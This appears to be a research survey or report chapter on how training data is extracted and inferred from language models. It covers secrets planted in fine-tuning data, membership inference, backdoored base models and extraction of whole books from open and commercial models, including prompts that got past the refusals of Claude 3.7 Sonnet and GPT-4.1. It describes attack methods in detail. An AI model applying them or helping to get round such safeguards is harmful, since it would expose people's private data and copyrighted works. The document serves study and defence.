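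The model never guessed an eight-digit secret. For each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the training set, it wrote 1,536 answers, at most ten of which were right. Those few successes made the model slightly more likely to produce the secrets, but still less likely than if it had picked two-digit numbers uniformly at random.

GRPO can store answers that the model already produces. On three-digit additions, supervised training and GRPO both reached about 94% accuracy. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. Tan and colleagues tested only one small model with an all-or-nothing reward, and they note that other rewards might lead GRPO to store more. For example, a reward that gave partial credit for each correct digit would let the model find a secret one digit at a time.

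Under supervised training, the adapter retained more information about an eight-digit secret when the secret appeared more often in the dataset. Each secret contains 26.4 bits, and the training went over the data three times. A secret that appeared once in the dataset left 4.5 bits in the adapter, which narrows the search by a factor of about 23 but leaves millions of candidates. A secret that appeared four times left 18.9 bits, for a roughly 1-in-180 chance of producing it on a single try. With 16 appearances, it left 23.8 bits, and the chance was about one in six.

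### Recovering ordinary text from fine-tuned models

Attackers can also recover ordinary text after a model has been trained on it only a few times. In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several open-weight models on 1,000 passages of varied text, about 660 pages. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, had it generate 20 continuations of 50 tokens each, and picked the one whose likelihood had increased most relative to the original model. The attack succeeded if this continuation matched the passage exactly.

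For Meta's Llama-7B, the success rate was 0.6% after one epoch (one pass over the data), 10% after two, 60% after three and 90% after four. The rates for the other models also rose sharply between the second and third epochs. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion language models, which fill in gaps instead of writing from left to right. Five epochs on Enron emails raised the precision of four extraction methods from near zero to between 18% and 35%.

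SAFR AI Lab's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a summary by the same research group, describes the result as recovering over half of the fine-tuning set. This is somewhat overstated, because the passages averaged about 440 tokens and the test covered only the 50 tokens that followed a known beginning. An attacker might continue from there, but the experiment didn't measure how far.

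The attacker may need to know fewer than 50 tokens. After two epochs, the largest models, prompted with only the first two tokens of a passage, had at least a one-in-ten chance of producing the next 25 correctly for nearly 30% of passages. If every ticket began with the customer's name, a rival who knew the firm's customers could use their names as prompts.

To pick out the right continuation, an attacker needs the ratio of its probabilities under the tuned and original models, and can't calculate it if the firm's service returns only text. Returning only text gives limited protection after four epochs of fine-tuning, when Llama-7B gave 91% of the tested continuations a probability above 10%. An attacker who repeated the same prompt would often get the same continuation back, which is itself a sign of memorization.

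### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference needs a much weaker trace than extraction does, because training only has to have lowered the model's loss on a record. But a low loss alone is weak evidence that the record was in the training data, because any model can easily predict a bland ticket like "Thank you, this is now resolved".

The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, solves this by comparison. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have seen the record $x$ and others haven't. The losses of the two groups give two distributions. The attacker then measures the target model's loss $\ell$ on the record and calculates

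$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ was in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ was not in the training data})}$$

Suppose the reference models' losses on a ticket average 2.0 if they trained on it and 2.4 if they didn't, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the firm's assistant has a loss of 2.05, that loss is about 4.5 times as likely if the ticket was in the training data as if it wasn't. If the two distributions are accurate, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the loss catches more training tickets than a cutoff on this ratio does at the same rate of false alarms.

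Training many large reference models for an attack is usually too expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether cheaper attacks on language models had failed because they skipped this training. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each on web text and used 128 reference models per attack.

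They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. So LiRA works on pretrained models, but not well, and the formula of Morris and colleagues suggests that recent models would be even harder to attack.

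Repetition helped the attacker here too. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Training a larger model for ten epochs raised its AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Dataset size had a less regular effect. With a single pass, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters peaked at 0.75 with about a million examples, and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets. One possible reason for the low AUC on very small datasets is that a single pass gives the model too few steps to learn much from any example.

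Some predictions were more confident than the average suggests, but these weren't reliable either. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 287 weren't. Hayes and colleagues also couldn't extract any of the 713 true members with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a text was in a model's training data without being able to extract it.

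Fine-tuned models are much easier targets because the attacker can often download the original model, which wasn't trained on the private data, and use it as a reference. Wang and colleagues divided the tuned model's loss on a text by the original model's loss. After a single epoch, when extraction almost always failed, this test had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 and identified about 95% of the texts used in fine-tuning, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A customer could use the same test to check whether the accounting firm had trained on its tickets, if the firm's service returned probabilities and the customer knew which model the firm had started from.

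Wang and colleagues had some success on pretrained models with another approach, which requires the weights and a sample of known training data. They trained a classifier on the size of the gradients each text produced. On a model with a billion parameters, it identified 22% of the texts that were in the training data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. About 1,000 known examples were enough for good results, so a court or regulator could run such a test without obtaining the developer's whole dataset.

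### Tampered base models

All these experiments assume that nobody tampered with the original model before fine-tuning. A firm that downloads a model usually can't check this, and a dishonest provider can alter the weights so that the data later used for fine-tuning is easier to recover.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built models that store individual training examples. In a simple unit of a neural network, the gradient for the weights is the input multiplied by a single number, so a training step adds a scaled copy of the input to the weights. Thousands of later steps normally blur that copy. Their units respond to very few inputs and then switch off, which preserves the copy until training ends.

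Researchers tampered with pretrained image and text classifiers before they were fine-tuned, then reconstructed dozens of the fine-tuning examples, including nearly perfect sentences. Reconstruction required access to the fine-tuned weights, but a simpler version of the attack let someone with only query access determine with 100% accuracy whether a chosen record had been in the data. The tampering reduced the models' accuracy somewhat and sometimes ruined the fine-tuning altogether. The researchers tested only classifiers in which all the weights were retrained, so the result may not apply to a chat assistant with a LoRA adapter.

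*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on chat models by the provider. Before release, the provider trains the model to repeat user queries from its training data when given a particular instruction. After another developer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat queries from that developer's training data. Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word through ordinary questions and answers, and up to 94.9% when they knew the queries' opening words.

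In one comparison, the instruction recovered 40% of the queries from a model with the hidden training and 9% from a model without it. Standard tests of general ability showed no loss that would have warned the developer. The developer could check for this by asking the model for its training data, but the provider can tie the behaviour to a nonsense phrase that nobody would think to try. The attack drew 2,000 answers for each opening word, so a limit on queries would slow it down.

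The attack relies on the developer computing the loss on the users' queries as well as the answers, which several popular fine-tuning tools do by default. If the accounting firm computed the loss only on its engineers' replies, the model would be much less likely to memorize the customers' messages, though it could still memorize the replies.

In federated learning, several organizations fine-tune a model together by exchanging weights instead of data, so a participant can also tamper with the weights during training. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, found that training on sensitive text such as phone numbers mostly changed the MLP layers near the end of the model. A participant who only analysed the shared weights reconstructed up to 63% of the others' sensitive sequences, and one who altered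 those layers during training reconstructed up to 71%.

A firm can use a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, to confirm that its download matches the developer's release. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a separate paper with the same main title as Feng and Tramèr's, recommends using checksums to detect altered copies of public models. Checksums don't help if the original developer tampered with the model.

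## Tests on open-weight models: how much training text can be read back

Researchers who plant secrets in training data choose what the secrets look like and how often they appear. To measure how much ordinary text real models have stored, researchers need models with public weights and at least partly known training data. These include Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and Meta's Llama models, whose training data included Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books.

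### Why one answer undercounts

The standard test checks whether a model, given 50 tokens of known training text (the prefix), produces the next 50 (the suffix) exactly. Fifty tokens of English are a little under 40 words. The model usually generates one continuation by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can miss text that the model has stored. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the training data of Pythia 12B, which has 12 billion parameters. The model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix but second for the 37th, so greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. Drawing each token at random from the 40 most likely instead gave a 16.2%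 chance of reproducing the whole suffix, because once the correct 37th token was picked, the model again ranked every later token first.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability $q$ that a single sample reproduces the suffix. Calculating it takes no sampling, only one pass over the passage to multiply together the probabilities of the correct tokens. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples succeeds is

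$$1-(1-q)^n$$

and reaching a chance of $p$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

samples. If $q = 0.01$, a 90% chance of success takes $\ln 0.1 / \ln 0.99 \approx 229.1$, or 230 samples. The Pythia passage would take 14.

With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced the suffixes of 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. With enough samples, the share rose to 9.04%, the maximum for that sampling method. For Pythia 12B, the shares were 3.07% and 16.07%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what someone would extract with a few ordinary queries. The 2.8B model needed more than 17 samples per email before the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of being reproduced matched the greedy rate.

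The choice of measure can change which model looks safer. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding, but a lower rate with sampling, regardless of how many samples they allowed.

### Telling memory from guesswork

A model can produce a predictable passage without having memorized it, so researchers run the same test on text that was not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from a spam dataset. With 500,000 samples per email, 0.3% of these unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

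Short matches are much less reliable evidence of memorization than long ones. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Using greedy decoding, the model reproduced ten-token suffixes from 7.54% of the earlier passages. Results on the later passages implied a false-alarm rate of 1.84%, so guesswork could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

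Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule. To limit false alarms to a rate $\alpha$, they calculate the model's probability for each of $N$ unseen passages and find the $K$-th highest, where

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor$$

A passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than a threshold set using passages the model wasn't trained on. With 5,000 of these unseen passages and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest probability among them. After subtracting the expected false alarms, 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes passed this test, compared with only 1.06% of the ten-token ones. The longer suffixes appear less often in the model's output but are better evidence of memorization when they do.

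The rule works only if the unseen passages resemble the tested ones in every other respect. A customer who wanted to show that the accounting firm's assistant had memorized a ticket would need similar tickets that the firm had never used for training.

### Near-copies and partly memorized text

An exact-match test rejects a copy that differs from the original by one space. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also accept continuations that differ from the true suffix by up to five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. There are too many of these to check individually, since two substitutions alone allow more than a trillion variants. Their program follows the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close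 enough to the original. The total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near-verbatim copy, and calculating it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

For OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the share that counted as extracted depended heavily on the method:

| Condition for success | Exact copies only | Up to five edits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
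| A sample matches with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* were extractable only if near-copies counted, and 1,289 of them had no chance of being reproduced exactly. Many of the differences were trivial, such as the spacing around a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on several editions of the novel.

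Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, study text that the model has nearly memorized. In a suffix of $n$ tokens, they count the number $k$ of tokens that the model does not rank first. The Pythia passage has $k = 1$ and $n = 50$. They report that earlier attacks, which rely on greedy decoding, miss around 90% of partly memorized training data, and that $k$ tends to be smaller in larger models.

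To recover such text, they compare the model's probability for each possible next token with the probabilities from reference models, and favour tokens to which the target model gives unusually high probability. This method requires token probabilities but not the weights. It recovered ten-token suffixes in which the model had ranked up to two tokens wrongly. Ten tokens is short enough for guessing to affect the result, as the Wikipedia test shows, and a model can rank eight out of ten tokens correctly in a predictable sentence that was not in its training data. The reference models should correct for some of this, because they also give predictable tokens high probability.

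### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of individual books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, testing 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They chose 100 at random and picked the others to include popular works, obscure ones and books by authors who had sued Meta.

A 100-token window moved through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if the model, given the first 50 tokens, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the last 50. This threshold requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall within the last 50 tokens of at least one extracted passage.

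Most models had memorized little of most books. Coverage for Llama 3.1 70B was below 2% for most books but above 10% for many others. It was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The same model's extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%.

Raising the required probability shows how easily the text comes out. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

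| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

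As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which were probably in its training data from other sources. They also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the 0.1% threshold. In one of these novels, the likeliest of about 62,000 passages had roughly a one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

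The test supplies 50 tokens of the true text each time, so high coverage doesn't mean that a reader without the book could get it out of the model. The researchers tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, continuing from its own output instead of the true text. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting.

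*Harry Potter* is an extreme case, and much of what a model has memorized is impractical to extract. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code* and used a newer book by the same author to set a lower threshold for memorization. The threshold was the highest probability the model gave to any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But an attacker who drew 100,000 samples per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% if near-copies are included. The 68.5% figure has no known error rate, because the threshold comes from a single comparison book.

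None of these figures gives the rate for a typical document. The rate may be quite different for a web page or a support ticket than for a published book, and half of the books weren't a random sample even of Books3. Lemley and Cooper report that other researchers' estimates range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

### Size, repetition and context

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prefix (summarized in Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, 2025). Later research has found that all three trends hold on average, but with many exceptions.

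In *The Great Gatsby*, the number of extractable passages, including near-copies, rose from 240 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 535 for the 13-billion version and 4,324 for the 70-billion version. But a larger model doesn't always yield more of a book. At the 50% level, Pythia 12B yielded more than twice as much of *Sandman Slim* as Llama 3.1 70B did. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but only about 6% for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models usually memorized more of a book than older ones of similar size, so the way developers train a model also matters.

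Hayes and colleagues confirmed the effect of repetition with telephone numbers that appear several times in the Pile. The effect also appears with Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The seven largest models in the books study had all memorized the same two passages from the novel, and both contain quotations that are common online.

Text that appears only once in the training data can also be extracted. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,000 passages from a public extraction contest that each appear only once in the Pile, and recovered about half of them. The rate is probably this high because of how the organizers chose the passages, since Pythia 1B reproduced only 0.76% of the Enron emails with greedy decoding. Ranking the candidate answers by membership inference did little better than picking the most likely one.

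Longer prefixes can greatly increase how much of a book is extractable. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Some parts of other books could not be extracted at any prefix length tested, and longer prefixes did not make the unseen books extractable.

*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) tested 100,000 passages and found some that could be extracted only with shorter prompts, from smaller models, or from versions saved earlier in training. Combining the results of several saved versions raised the extraction rate by up to half, and combining several kinds of attack doubled it. This was true even of models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. But the researchers could count any success because they knew the true continuations, while an outsider would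 also have to pick out the right answer from a larger number of wrong ones.

Text placed in front of the prefix, such as a document an assistant looks up before it answers, also affects whether a passage can be extracted. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) scored 50,000 web passages with and without such a document. Adding the document sometimes made a new passage extractable, but more often it made an extractable passage unextractable. Passages the model was already likely to reproduce were largely unaffected, especially when the prefix was long. The researchers counted a passage as extractable at a probability of only about one in nine million, so many of the passages that changed status were of little use to an attacker with or without the document.

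### Filling in redacted text

A prefix test uses only the text before the missing part, but diffusion language models can also use the text after it because they fill in gaps. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* compares the two approaches on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 passages. The model completed a 100-token passage exactly in 0.18% of cases when given the first 50 tokens, and in 0.41% when given the first 25 and the last 25.

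The method works far better when only a short detail is missing. After fine-tuning on Enron emails, LLaDA correctly filled in 40.5% of masked email addresses and 28.9% of masked telephone numbers. The figures before fine-tuning were 1.4% and 0.3%, so nearly all of its correct answers came from the emails. If a court ordered the accounting firm to release its tickets with the personal details blacked out, someone with a diffusion model trained on the originals could restore many of those details.

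An ordinary model isn't necessarily safer. After fine-tuning on the same emails, Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% of the addresses from only the text before each address. When the researchers drew 16 candidates and used the text after the address to choose among them, it recovered about 50%. Further training of LLaDA on general instructions made the addresses harder to recover but had little effect on the recovery of telephone numbers.

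These results concern only fine-tuning data, because the developers of LLaDA have not published its pretraining data.

### Recovering post-training data

Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage carefully, and a competitor may want that data more than any web page. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing any of the data in advance.

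Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed format, with a special marker at the start of each speaker's turn. These markers first appear in post-training, so a model given only the marker for a user's turn tends to write a user's question and then an answer, both in the style of its post-training data. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 13B this way many times and compared each output with the 939,000 published examples from its supervised fine-tuning.

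Very few of the first 100,000 outputs closely matched the training data character by character. The researchers then used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They estimate that at least ten times as much of the output matched the training data by this measure. In one example, the model wrote a multiple-choice question asking for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example had the same question, worked solution and correct answer, but different wrong options. The two scored 0.70 for similarity of characters and 0.986 for similarity of meaning.

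The second measure, a match in meaning, suits a competitor, who needs useful exercises but not their exact wording. Barbero and colleagues report that a base model trained on extracted data achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance. But a match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than 50 identical tokens, because a model trained on thousands of similar arithmetic questions could write a new one that happens to resemble an existing example.

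The attack works on open models because the user controls the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that a commercial service normally adds itself. The books study has a similar limitation because it used models that only continue a text, whereas a commercial assistant replies in conversation and may have filters that block long quotations. An extraction rate from an open model is therefore a poor guide to what a commercial service would output.

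## Tests on commercial services: training text recovered through public interfaces

Researchers have recovered training text from commercial services, ranging from short snippets to nearly complete novels, even though providers keep the model weights private and the services may refuse a request or block an answer. Because providers rarely disclose their training data, researchers also have to show that the recovered text was in it.

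### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI had published the model, so querying it was free, but the researchers used only the text and probabilities that a query interface could return. They generated many samples and selected those with suspiciously high probabilities, for example compared with a second model. More than 600 of the 1,800 selected samples were word-for-word training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. Some of the text appeared in only one training document, though a document can repeat the same text many times.

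The 600 sequences made up about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, argue that the yield was this low mainly because people had to check each candidate by hand with web searches. They built a nine-terabyte collection of web text and automatically searched it for every 50-token stretch of a model's output. They chose 50 after finding that newly published news articles, apart from quotations, never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with an older collection.

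"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" (Nasr et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT (the model GPT-3.5 Turbo), which at first seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The paper tentatively attributes this to alignment, the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant and teaches it to decline some requests. A new prompt made the model abandon its chat style and write like a base model, one that has had only pretraining, and it then produced training text 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. The paper reports recovering more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in query fees and estimates that further queries could yield over ten times as many.

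Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers have since refined their defences, which include training models to refuse such requests and filtering prompts and answers. These defences did not remove the text from the weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) recounts that some of the same researchers later fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles.

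### Whole books from four services

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 would reproduce entire books.

In the first phase, the researchers gave the service part of a book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They went on to the second phase if the answer reproduced at least 60% of the rest of that opening in one unbroken run of words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first and the researchers had to get past their safeguards.

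In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the service to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the service returned a refusal or a statement that the book had ended, or when they reached a fixed limit on requests. As in the experiment that regenerated *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that departs from the book's text has only its own output to continue from.

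To score the result, a program finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the output and in the book. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs if they are at most ten words apart and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The score is the near-verbatim recall:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the remaining blocks}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

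Suppose a service reproduces 60 words of a novel exactly, gets the next five wrong and then reproduces another 55. The program joins the two runs into one block and counts all 115 matching words. It doesn't count an isolated run of 90 words. The score therefore misses some real extraction, but the matches it counts are very unlikely to be due to chance.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run on each service gave these results:

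| Service | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-verbatim block | Requests to continue | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. The service refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the figure is weak evidence of what the model's weights contain. When the researchers started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text.

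*Harry Potter* is an extreme case here, as it was for the open models. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books. They chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, yet most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. Even a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

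As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The first phase failed on every service, as it did with one of the older books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. Because the control never reached the second phase, it doesn't directly test how the scoring treats hundreds of pages of output about an unfamiliar book. That gap matters little when the scoring ignores matches shorter than 100 words.

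Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the services. They used different settings for each one, tuned those settings to recover more text, and mostly report the single most successful run. Gemini's recall for *Harry Potter* varied considerably when only the settings changed. A fair comparison would need many more runs under the same conditions.

The researchers notified the four providers in September 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though the researchers don't say that their report was the reason. In December, their procedure still worked on some of the services. Newer models have since replaced all four tested models, so the results don't measure extraction rates for the services on sale in late 2026.

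### Fine-tuning a service on other books

Several providers let customers fine-tune models without access to the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used this option to look for books the models had learned in earlier training.

The researchers divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each in about half as many words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into the original text. They tested the models on summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning data, generating 100 answers per summary.

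In one set of tests, researchers tested each model on a book after fine-tuning it on the same author's other books. These tests covered 30 books by 15 authors. In another set, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors.

By Liu and colleagues' measure, GPT-4o's answers covered an average of 7.4% of a book before fine-tuning, and the longest verbatim passage in any answer was 26 words. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35% for books by the same author and 49% for books by other authors. The average for other authors' books may be higher because they included more bestsellers. Liu and colleagues found that coverage rose with a book's popularity, measured by its number of Goodreads ratings.

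The study's main result is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a held-out book, with single verbatim runs of more than 460 words. The long runs are strong evidence of memorization, but the coverage percentages are much weaker evidence.

### What the coverage figure counts

A word in the book counts as covered if it lies in a run of at least five words that also appears in one of the answers:

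$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the book in at least one matching run of five or more words}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

The program compares every answer with the whole book, and a single match covers every place the phrase occurs. It removes five-word sequences that were already in the prompt.

With 100 answers per excerpt, a model writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. For a book of 100,000 words, that is 10 million words. Even a phrase that occurs on average once in 10 million words of similar prose has about a 63% chance of turning up by accident:

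$$1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

Many five-word phrases are far more common than that.

Cooper, who co-wrote the study of the four services and several of the studies of open models, argues that the coverage figures are invalid for this reason. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, coverage was between 20% and 51%, but no answer contained more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was based on. For example, GPT-4o's coverage of Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis* was 43%, but its longest run was 17 words.

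Cooper also objected that the paper did not report the lengths of the matches. The current version does. It assigns each covered word to the longest run that contains it, and multiplying those shares by average coverage gives a rough breakdown for the average book:

| Length of run | Share of book, same author | Share of book, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| 10–19 words | 2.4% | 5.7% |
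| 20–49 words | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 50 words or more | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the average coverage comes from matches too short to be good evidence of memorization on their own. Runs of five to nine words account for 76.6% of the covered words in books by other authors and 89.8% in books by the same author. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that the coverage does not come from short generic matches, and point out that 5.6% of the covered words in books by other authors are in runs of more than 50 words.

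Some books are exceptions. Runs of more than 50 words recovered from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and over 40% of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Runs of that length from Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*.

### Chance, and hints in the summaries

The current version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Coverage averaged 0.90% when Liu and colleagues compared a book directly with an unrelated book, and 11.10% when they compared the book with the fine-tuned models' answers about an unrelated book.

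The second figure is higher than the 7.4% that the original GPT-4o scored when writing about the right book. Fine-tuning on novels therefore seems to raise coverage partly by making a model's prose more like a novel's, even when the model isn't recalling the book.

Averages of 35% and 49% are well above 11%, but that control doesn't account for a second source of false matches. In the main tests, the prompt is a detailed summary of the passage the model is supposed to reproduce. In Cooper's made-up example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". That sentence could match eight words of the book even if the model had memorized none of it. The program wouldn't remove the match, because the summary never has five of those words in a row. For GPT-4o, the researchers' code also included an instruction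 to use every sentence of the summary in order.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* shows that a prompt can make a model output a sentence it has not memorized. Cooper and colleagues used a published method that searches for a short prompt to produce a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized because its training had ended years earlier.

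Liu and colleagues tested whether summaries that revealed more of the original led to more extraction. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, four measures of overlap between summary and excerpt barely correlated with the length of the longest verbatim match. This supports their account of the long runs, but it doesn't show how many of the five-word matches come from the summaries. Repeating the procedure on books published after the models' training, as Cooper recommends, would be a better control, because the false coverage measured on those books would include matches caused by the summaries.

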